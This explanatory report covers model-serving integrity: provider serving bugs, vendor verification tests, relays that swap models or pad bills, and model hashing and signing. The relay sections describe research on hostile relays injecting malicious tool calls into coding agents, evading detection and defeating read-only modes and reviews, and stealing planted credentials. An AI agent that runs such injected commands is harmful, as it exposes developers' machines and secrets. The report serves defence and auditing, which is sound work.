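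The third bug was in the software that chose tokens on TPUs. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that this software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could rank different tokens highest, and engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. With some model configurations and batch sizes, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens could pick entirely the wrong ones. The fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company then switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

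Customers who bought from Anthropic directly fared worse than those who used an intermediary. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect third-party platforms. Anthropic doesn't explain why the rates of routing errors differed, but separate deployments can evidently protect customers from a developer's mistakes. They can also delay fixes. The routing fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16, but it was still being rolled out on Bedrock when Anthropic published its account.

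Anthropic's usual checks missed all this. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of servers first, but Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and still did well on the tests. User complaints in early August looked like normal variation. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, making the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic can't see customers' conversations at all on today's Bedrock, so it would depend even more on AWS to investigate such faults there.

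Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure alone, so comparing the stored weights with their hashes would probably not have detected them. It promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Similar faults in 2026

Anthropic had another quality problem in spring 2026, this time in the software around the API. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse but did not affect the API. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. Later that month, a bug made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, so the model seemed forgetful. In April, Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its messages short.

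Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in that instruction. Later, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline.

Heavy load exposed a fault at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Users running complex programming tasks on its GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters, according to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. A customer who tests a model when traffic is low could easily miss such a problem.

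### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, publishes their weights, which lets many hosts run the models without its involvement. Users complained about tool calls, the structured messages a model produces to make other software do things like run a search or edit a file. One badly formatted call can stop a task. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that the company built a public test because performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it.

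Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's. It is an F1 score, which falls both when the host makes extra calls and when it misses some. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the required format. Moonshot published these results, among others, from tests on November 15, 2025:

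| Host or engine | K2 0905: similarity | K2 0905: correct format | K2 Thinking: similarity | K2 Thinking: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% | at least 73% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 100% | at least 73% | 86.91% |
| NovitaAI | at least 80% | 100% | 72.22% | 96.46% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 96.70% | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| Together | at least 80% | 71.96% | at least 73% | 84.63% |
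| Groq | 69.52% | 100% | not listed | not listed |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% | not listed | not listed |
| vLLM (engine) | at least 80% | 76.00% | at least 73% | 87.22% |

The thresholds of 80% and 73% allow for random variation, since Moonshot's own API averaged only 84% and 76% on repeated runs. Nebius fell well below that range, making 644 tool calls with K2 0905 where Moonshot's API made 1,274. DeepInfra formatted every call correctly with one model but about one in eight incorrectly with the other, so a host's good result on one model is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

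Moonshot competes with these hosts, and it tested many of them through OpenRouter, which could have introduced faults of its own. But it publishes half the test set, so hosts can rerun part of the test. A low format score also doesn't show that a host has altered the weights. Baseten, Together, AtlasCloud and Volc all scored 72 to 73% for format with K2 0905, close to the 76% for vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. These hosts may have been running ordinary software without Moonshot's extra checks.

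vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much damage software can do without any change to the weights. An engineer ran K2 0905 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's API. There were three faults:

- Kimi's template needs a particular setting to add the marker that opens the model's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passed on only settings that the tokenizer's code explicitly declared, and it silently dropped this one. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
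- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, a data structure the template didn't expect. The template then copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- vLLM expected each tool call to have an ID such as "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote "search:2", especially after seeing similar IDs earlier in the conversation, and vLLM threw the call away. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old IDs before the model sees them.

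The post's final results table shows 1,007 valid calls after the repairs, although its text gives 971. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's API blocks such calls using a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked.

Moonshot made several of the repairs in the template and tokenizer files on Hugging Face. A platform that had pinned the earlier commit for security would have kept the faulty files until somebody approved the new ones. The update didn't change the weights hash, which is another reason to hash every file.

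Moonshot broadened its testing in April 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark scores had come from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. Other differences between hosts remained, and the new Kimi Vendor Verifier checks for them with six tests.

The first test checks that a host enforces the required settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the documentation for one version of this test, says that a correct Kimi K2 host should score 1.0 both for rejecting forbidden values and for accepting the defaults. Two other tests use images, and one uses long mathematics problems to expose memory faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The rest cover tool calls and programming.

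The whole set takes about 15 hours to run on two eight-GPU servers, which is manageable for a host but too much for most customers. Moonshot gave scores only for its own API at launch and promised a public leaderboard of hosts. It also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

### What to record and when to tell customers

Even if a model ID guarantees the same weights, the model's answers can differ. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights stay fixed for the lifetime of an ID, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. To investigate such a change, a platform needs a history of its serving settings as well as the hash of the weights.

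| Part of the serving stack | What the platform should record |
|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Hashes of the chat template and tokenizer; any system prompt the platform adds; any rewriting of messages |
| Inference software | Engine and version; hash of the installed software; caching settings; tool-call parser; limits on output format |
| Precision | Number format of the weights and calculations; method and source files of any conversion |
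| Hardware | Type and number of chips; how the model is divided between them; batch limits |
| Sampling | Default and enforced values for temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and similar settings |
| Context | Maximum input and output; treatment of requests that exceed it |
| Filters | Version and thresholds of each filter on requests and answers |
| Routing | Rules for choosing servers and fallback models; which deployment answered each request |

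Each entry needs a start and end time so that staff can find the settings behind a disputed answer. Pape and colleagues also recommend that providers return a code with each response, called a system fingerprint, that lets customers track changes to the serving software. Customers who don't care about small changes can ignore it.

Platforms should tell customers in advance about changes that could invalidate the customers' own testing. These include lower precision, a new template or tokenizer, different sampling defaults, a shorter context window, a stricter filter and fallback to another model. An engine upgrade or a move to new chips needs a notice only if before-and-after tests show a difference larger than normal variation. Customers would learn to ignore notices if they got one for every update. A platform may have to install an urgent safety filter first and explain it afterwards.

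Platforms should notify customers of a fault as soon as they confirm it, with enough detail for customers to find the affected answers. Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a useful notice from Anthropic in August 2025 that named the model, described the symptoms and gave the exact 56.5-hour period. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from October 27, initially named the model and three affected API services but didn't describe the symptoms. That is reasonable in the first few minutes, but customers can't decide which answers to recheck until they know what went wrong and when.

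## What do relays and unofficial resellers do to requests and answers?

The serving faults at Anthropic and Moonshot's rivals were accidents in software that somebody was trying to run properly. A relay can also change things on purpose. It can harm a customer in four ways:

- It can send the request to a cheaper model than the one on the bill.
- It can alter the text of the request or the answer.
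- It can alter the tool calls that make the customer's software run commands or edit files.
- It can overcharge, or steal passwords and keys that pass through it.

The evidence is strongest for altered tool calls and stolen secrets, because researchers have observed relays doing both. The evidence that relays substitute cheaper models is less certain, because researchers usually have to infer the substitution from the answers.

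### Why a relay can read everything

A relay can read a customer's requests despite encryption, because the customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a separate one to the provider. The customer entered the relay's address and a key the relay issued, so the relay is the intended recipient and no warning appears.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes running relays inside secure hardware, describes how a relay handles a request. The relay checks the customer's key, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then passes the provider's answer to the customer and records the number of tokens for billing. The provider sees only a request from one of the relay's accounts, so it can't tell what the customer originally wrote, and the customer can't tell whether the relay returned the provider's exact answer.

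Relays also buy from other relays. Every relay in such a chain can read the whole exchange, but the customer usually knows only the first, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. One dishonest relay can change an answer without the others noticing. If the provider signed each answer, the signature would expose the change, but Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found that no provider enforced such a check between its model and the customer.

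### Why people use relays

Companies use documented relays mostly for convenience. Each developer has its own API, keys and bills, and a relay replaces them with one of each. Relays can also balance load between models, and some sell tokens at a discount, as Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. OpenRouter offered more than 400 models from over 60 providers by mid-2026, and Docker Hub, a site for packaged software, had recorded over 240 million downloads of LiteLLM. Both figures come from Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

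Shadow APIs, the resellers that don't document their upstream route, mainly sell access that customers can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran, and official prices and payment methods are a barrier for many students and small research groups. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, identified 17 shadow APIs. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. These services are easy to start and to close. Eleven of the 17 used ready-made open-source software for reselling model access, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

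A reseller knows which model answered, but the customer sees only a name and a price. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't judge quality and sellers of bad goods drive out sellers of good ones. A reseller who buys the real model for every request has to cover its cost, so one who quietly sends half the requests to a small open model can charge less and still earn more.

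### A cheaper model than the one on the bill

To find their 17 services, Zhang and colleagues started with papers from two 2024 conferences. They identified 92 projects whose code called language model APIs, and 21 of those projects used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, and repeated this until they found no new services. The 17 services appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

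The researchers audited three popular services (A, E and H) in depth between September and December 2025. They tested eight models at each, or 24 endpoints in total, and sent the same questions to the official APIs. They also ran a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers most resembled those of a different model. Another three matched the right model, but poorly.

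| Model requested | Best match at A | Best match at E | Best match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, but poor | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, but poor | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
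| DeepSeek-Chat | Older DeepSeek-V3 | Correct, but poor | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Customers got a worse model less often than the headline figure suggests. Six of the 11 mismatches point to a small open model or to one without extended reasoning, and one points to an older version. The other four point to a larger or newer model from the same developer, which is not what one would expect from a reseller trying to cheat. Customers may still have overpaid, since service A charged about seven times the official price for the endpoint it sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

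The fingerprint test can also misidentify the substitute. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Small models do badly on the mathematics test, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% in the same audit. The endpoints were therefore probably not running GLM-4-9B, and its fingerprint may just have been the closest match in the researchers' collection.

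Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in behaviour as evidence that a service doesn't reproduce the official one, but not as proof that it substituted a model. A fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it or show that the operator intended it. They don't extend their results on behaviour and identity to the 14 services they didn't audit in depth.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. This is the researchers' most alarming result, but it may not involve substitution, because the fingerprint test identified the right model every time. They suggest that the sellers may have turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. That doesn't explain why three separately run services scored within a percentage point of each other. A shared upstream supplier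 would explain it, and so would a quirk in how the test handled the relays' answers. In either case, a customer who relied on the official score would have badly misjudged the service.

Research that uses such services can reach wrong conclusions in less obvious ways. With one jailbreak method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1, while the versions served by shadow APIs scored about 0.67. A safety researcher using a shadow API would have concluded that Google's model resisted the attack better than it did.

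Paying more for a shadow API may not get a buyer more accurate answers. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an API's price and its loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints at three sellers are too few to rule one out. Service H charged 9% above the official rate for the GPT-4o-mini endpoint that resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and accepted ordinary customers paying by card or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, and asked each one five times. They flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten for answering differently from the official API. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst relay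 got 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions right, compared with 100% for the official API.

When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. One relay that charged the official price had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The most likely explanation is that some requests went to an older model, though Wu and colleagues don't claim to have identified one.

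A relay that passes such a test may still be substituting another model for some requests. The researchers simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, and their method flagged it only 4% of the time.

The problem isn't limited to shadow APIs either. Lin and colleagues measured ten commercial gateways and report silent substitutions among them.

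### Altered text

A relay can alter a request most simply by shortening it. An application normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a relay can save money by dropping the early part. Lin and colleagues tested for this with a 25-turn conversation. They gave the model an identity and told it a user's preference, talked about other things, changed the preference, and then asked for both the identity and the preference. Models on some gateways remembered less than they should have. Either trimming or a switch to a weaker model partway through could cause this.

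A relay can also add its own instructions. In the second round of tests by Wu and colleagues, one relay's Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, while the official API refused one. An added instruction, an extra filter or a different model could have caused those refusals.

The same researchers looked for malicious additions to answers. They sent ordinary requests for code and installation instructions, screened 3,332 answers for suspicious software packages, hidden commands and strange web addresses, and confirmed no malicious additions. If the answers were statistically independent, the true rate of additions that their method could confirm would be below 0.09%.

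The study's results are reassuring about ordinary requests to relays that take credit cards. But it excluded relays that required cryptocurrency, large deposits or a language other than English, and dishonest relays may be more common among those. Its requests also contained no passwords and weren't part of long sessions that a relay could exploit, so an operator waiting for a valuable target would have had no reason to act.

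### Altered tool calls

An AI agent acts on strange answers that a person can ignore. The agent asks the model what to do, runs the tool calls that come back, reports the results to the model and repeats. A coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine and can execute commands and install software. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out, an altered tool call runs with the developer's permissions. The relay changes the call after the model has finished responding, so the model's safety training can't prevent the change. If the format is still valid, the agent has no obvious reason to reject the call.

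To find relays that do this, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers registered with each relay, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, let the agent execute every tool call and watched what happened.

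One paid relay (3.6% of the paid group) and eight free relays (2% of the free group) inserted malicious code. Two relays tried to avoid detection. One behaved normally for 50 requests before it changed anything. The other acted only when an agent was working on a project written in Rust or Go and running commands without asking for approval.

Nine is a minimum, since other relays may misbehave only under conditions that the tests never met. The sample also leans heavily towards free services of unknown origin, so the rates don't apply to a large documented router. But for someone choosing a free relay from a public forum, a 2% chance of getting one that attacks their computer is very high.

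Wu and colleagues saw a milder problem, in which four of the relays they tested returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from one relay, and all were to a dummy tool that the researchers had declared. The official APIs never did this, and no relay did it in the second round. A fault in converting between API formats seems more likely than an attack, but the researchers couldn't determine the cause. They recommend that the customer's software reject any tool call it hasn't permitted.

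Fu and colleagues tested what happens when a hostile relay sends a harmful tool call. They wrote 400 harmful calls and inserted them, one per run, into recorded sessions in which four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) worked on three real software bugs. Some insertions replaced the model's whole answer, and others came with an explanation that made the harmful step look routine. The agents blocked none of the calls in any of the permission modes tested.

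The relay's tampering worked even in Claude Code's planning mode, which is meant to be read-only. The restriction was only an instruction to the model, and the relay altered the tool call after the model had followed that instruction. The agents' built-in automatic reviews also failed, because the review requests went through the same relay.

A separate reviewing model did better when the researchers connected to it directly. It blocked 39 to 64% of the harmful calls, depending on the model and how well the researchers had disguised the attack. A list of approved web domains and software packages blocked 31 to 44%. Both defences also stopped legitimate work. About half of the calls that the least discriminating reviewer blocked were harmless.

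Users might not notice an attack from the results. Across four models, the share of tasks that Claude Code completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points when the relay interfered.

These figures measure what a hostile relay can do, not how many relays are hostile. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and tried each one only once per task in each configuration, so the exact rates will differ elsewhere. But any agent that receives all its instructions through a relay has the same basic weakness, because it has to trust the relay as much as it trusts the model. It is safer to connect agents directly to the provider, or to run them in an isolated environment that holds nothing worth stealing.

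### Padded bills and stolen secrets

Providers charge by the token, and the relay itself reports the token count. A customer can easily check the arithmetic on the bill, but not the count. To check the counts, Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to relays and to the official APIs. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did.

The official API counted 36 input tokens for one question, while two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. All three relays reported 4,224 of those tokens as cached, meaning the provider had processed them before and charged less for them. Either a long hidden instruction at the start of every request or a false count would produce this pattern.

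The third relay's account balance showed that it did charge for the extra tokens. At its listed prices, they made the input for that question about 17 times as expensive. The input still cost less than a tenth of a cent, so only a customer with very many requests would notice. This relay was one of the cheap ones, but its low advertised price per token was a poor guide to what a short question would cost.

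Wu and colleagues could compare balances with reported usage at only six relays. At all six, the charges matched the listed prices to the cent, so an auditor who checked only prices would have approved every bill. Lin and colleagues, however, report gateways whose charges differed from their published prices.

Stolen secrets can cost users far more. Coding agents often send file contents to the model, and these may include passwords or cloud account keys. Liu and colleagues tested whether relays would use such secrets by planting canary credentials, working keys that alert their owner when somebody tries them. Seventeen relays used the researchers' AWS keys, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key had passed through it.

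Relays that used stolen secrets outnumbered those that altered tool calls by about two to one. Stealing secrets doesn't change the answer, so a relay can copy its customers' keys and still pass every comparison with the official API. This test would also have missed any relay that stored keys to use later.

Even an honest relay can expose its customers if it buys from the wrong supplier. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Help Net Security reports that other people found these decoys and built them into their own routes.

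The decoys handled about two billion tokens. The traffic contained 99 credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The people using those agents probably didn't know the decoys existed. A malicious operator of the decoys could have sent commands to hundreds of computers.

### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, open-source relay software from an honest maker, and used it against its users. Python developers usually install LiteLLM from PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, where it gets about 3 million downloads a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026).

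On March 24 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. They searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep API keys, and sent what they found to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked official but did not belong to LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

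*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports 46,996 downloads in that time, based on a count by Daniel Hnyk. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the number of victims was probably smaller. But a gateway is an especially good target for this kind of theft because it holds a company's keys to every model provider the company uses. The malicious code was also in the gateway program itself, where it could have altered answers, although LiteLLM describes only the theft of credentials.

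*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code before each release. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same origin. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so its release system fetched a compromised one. Trivy ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, and that environment also held the long-lived passwords for publishing packages. The attacker used those passwords to upload the malicious versions directly to PyPI, without having to change LiteLLM's public source code.

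Pinning also determined who was affected. Companies that used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. So were companies that had pinned LiteLLM itself to an earlier version. But Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. A developer could therefore have installed a malicious version without choosing to use LiteLLM.

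Checking the hash on PyPI would not have exposed the malicious package, because the hash would have matched it. To verify its older releases, LiteLLM compared each package with the corresponding source code and published the hashes of those that matched. It also began signing its Docker images. Users who check the signature can now detect a fake image from an attacker who has stolen only the publishing password, as long as LiteLLM keeps the signing key where a compromised scanner can't reach it.

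## How should a platform record and check a hash for every model version?

A platform can catch most swapped, altered or incomplete model files with a fairly simple routine. It hashes every file on arrival, compares the hashes with the developer's signed list, keeps the result permanently, and repeats the comparison whenever the files move or a server loads them. The full routine is a recommendation, but several vendors already follow parts of it.

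### From delivery to deployment

1. Agree in advance how the developer will sign. The platform gets the developer's public key, or the account name the developer signs under, by a separate route such as the contract, so that an attacker who replaces the files can't replace the key as well.
2. Receive the files over an authenticated channel, on which each company has proved its identity to the other. Put them in storage that no production server can read.
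3. Hash each file before any program opens it. Hashing only reads the bytes, so it can't set off code hidden in a file.
4. Build the manifest, a list with one line per file giving its path and hash. Sort the lines by path, because two computers may list the same folder in different orders and would then produce different manifests for identical files.
5. Hash the manifest. The result is a single value that identifies the whole version.
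6. Check the signature on the developer's manifest, then compare the two manifests line by line. A changed hash, a missing file and an extra file all count as mismatches.
7. Write a version record and add it to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
8. Compare the files with the manifest again after every copy, at every load, and at regular intervals in between.

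Most of the file checks follow *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that developers sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends that users verify the model straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

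The log needs some protection from the platform's own staff. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, anyone who edits an old record breaks the chain from that point on. An administrator could still rebuild the entire chain, so the platform should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the developer, who can use it to show whether earlier entries have since been changed.

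The longer a platform waits between checks, the more answers a failed check puts in doubt. If a server's files passed on Monday and failed on Friday, four days of answers are suspect. If a platform checks only on delivery and later discovers a problem, it may have to doubt every answer since the model arrived.

### When the hashes don't match

A hash mismatch should stop the model from loading. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes such a check for KServe, widely used open-source software for running models on clusters of servers. The server would also refuse to start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. Otherwise, an attacker who can replace a model could avoid the check by deleting the signature stored beside it.

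This strictness lets the same attacker keep a service offline, which Kliukovkin considers the right trade-off. The proposal also has a mode that issues a warning but still starts the server. It doesn't protect anyone, but it is useful for a few weeks while a platform introduces signing.

After a mismatch, the platform's staff should:

- Move the files into quarantine, keep them as evidence, and download the model again. If the new copy matches, a damaged transfer or faulty disk is the likely cause.
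- Contact the developer through a known contact if the second copy fails too. The developer may have released a new version without saying so.
- Leave the expected hash alone until the developer has signed a new manifest. Editing it to clear the error defeats the purpose of the check.
- Take any affected server out of service and identify the answers it has given since its last successful check.
- Return an error to customers who asked for a pinned version if no good copy is available, instead of quietly serving them another version.

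*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each model and writes an audit record every time. The paper includes a test plan but no results yet.

The platform has to compare a model's files with the manifest of the specific version it intends to serve. A valid signature isn't enough because, as Kliukovkin points out, an attacker could substitute an older version, or a different model, that the same developer signed.

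### A worked example with three files

Suppose a small model consists of a chat template, a weights file and a tokenizer. Someone adds one sentence to the template, telling the model to recommend a particular software package, and leaves the other two files unchanged. The hashes below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Item | Hash before | Hash after | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
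| chat_template.jinja | 91c4e07a | 5d20bf36 | Yes |
| model.safetensors | 3fa81d5c | 3fa81d5c | No |
| tokenizer.json | c07e92b4 | c07e92b4 | No |
| Manifest (the three lines above) | a6135de8 | 0b9f74c1 | Yes |

Changing the template changes the manifest's hash, because the manifest contains the template's hash. The developer's signature covers the old manifest, so the altered files fail the check. Staff can then compare the two manifests and see that the template changed.

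If the developer itself had changed the template, as Moonshot did when it repaired Kimi's, it would sign a new manifest and the platform would create a new version record. The platform wouldn't need to download the weights again, because their hash would be unchanged.

*Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), by the software company Red Hat, shows the same effect on a real model. Red Hat signs a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, deletes its configuration file and runs the check again. The check fails even though the weights are intact.

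Many publishers don't sign the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a defender signs the weights but not the templates and other small files. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do this because people treat templates as code they can freely edit.

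### How long does hashing take?

Suppose a model takes up 1.4 TB and one hashing process reads 2 GB per second. Hashing the model would take 700 seconds, or just under 12 minutes. Sixteen processes running in parallel could finish in about 44 seconds if storage can supply a combined 32 GB per second.

The work also has to divide evenly. SHA-256 reads a file from beginning to end, so several workers can't share one file. If the weights come as 70 files of 20 GB, some workers get five files each and need 50 seconds.

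One solution is to hash large files in pieces. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing library that can hash each 1 GB piece separately and then hash the list of results. The final value differs from the hash of the whole file, so the developer and the platform have to use the same method and piece size.

Their measurements suggest that storage is the usual bottleneck. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Llama 3.1 8B (30 GB), which fitted in memory, took about one second to hash. Llama 3.1 405B, whose 2,276 GB repository didn't fit in memory, took 1,941 seconds, or about 1.2 GB per second for the whole machine. At that rate, 1.4 TB would take about 20 minutes, however many workers the platform assigned. Signing added about half a second to the hashing time, and checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds.

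A platform can avoid most of the delay from hashing by hashing files while they download. Kliukovkin tested this with 140 GB of data on a fairly slow disk. The download took 37 minutes with or without hashing, a difference of less than 0.1%. Hashing the files in a second pass brought the total to 57 minutes, an increase of 53%. Routine checks of stored copies require reading the files again, but they can run when the disks are less busy.

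### What belongs in a version record

The manifest identifies the files, but an investigator also needs to know where they came from, who approved them and which servers used them. The recommended fields below record this information. The declarations about format, code and scans draw on the release claims that Tan and colleagues list.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Names | Internal version number; the developer's name for the version; every model ID or alias that has pointed to it, with dates |
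| Files | Path, size and hash of each file; hash function and piece size; hash of the manifest |
| Origin | Sending company or repository; exact commit; time of receipt; channel used |
| Signature | The signature file; the signer's identity or key; result and time of the check |
| Parent | Manifest hash of the version it came from, if any; who converted or retrained it, and how |
| Contents | File formats; whether the release includes code; results of security scans, with the scanner's version |
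| Approval | Who approved the version, when, and on the basis of which tests |
| Deployments | Each server group or region; start and end times; result of every later hash check |
| Serving settings | A link to the dated history of the serving stack |
| Status | Quarantined, approved, withdrawn or retired, with dates and reasons |

The deployment field will probably take the most work to maintain, because servers start and stop all day. It also lets a platform work out which customers received answers from a bad version. The software that starts each server, rather than staff, should write the entry when the hash check passes.

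### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

A developer and a platform could invent their own manifest, but standard tools can check one in a shared format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced such a format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OMS signature is a separate file that sits beside the model, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model or alter its files. It lists every file with its hash, and the signature covers the complete list.

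Signing the list is better than signing each file on its own because, as Red Hat notes, individually signed files can be mixed. Someone could combine last year's template with this year's weights, and every signature would still be valid.

OMS works with ordinary keys and certificates, but these take effort to look after. A developer who keeps a signing key for years may lose it, and a thief who copies it can sign malicious models in the developer's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that PyPI dropped support for one traditional kind of signature because few people used it and many of the signatures couldn't be verified.

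Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, signing a model with it works as follows:

1. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token proving control of the account.
2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate typically lasts about 10 minutes.
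4. The software signs the manifest and no longer needs the private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The developer publishes the signature, certificate and proof in one file beside the model.

An automated training system can sign in the same way under its own identity, so no employee needs to handle a key.

Whoever checks a model's signature has to specify whose signature they expect. Anyone with a Google account can use Sigstore to sign any files, including a doctored copy of a famous model, and the signature will be mathematically valid. The check is useful only if the platform knows which account the real developer uses, so it should establish this before the first delivery.

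### What the public log adds

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record that its operator can't change without leaving evidence. It combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, forming a tree with a single hash at the top. Changing an old entry would change the top hash, and outsiders who had kept an earlier copy of that hash could prove that the record had been altered.

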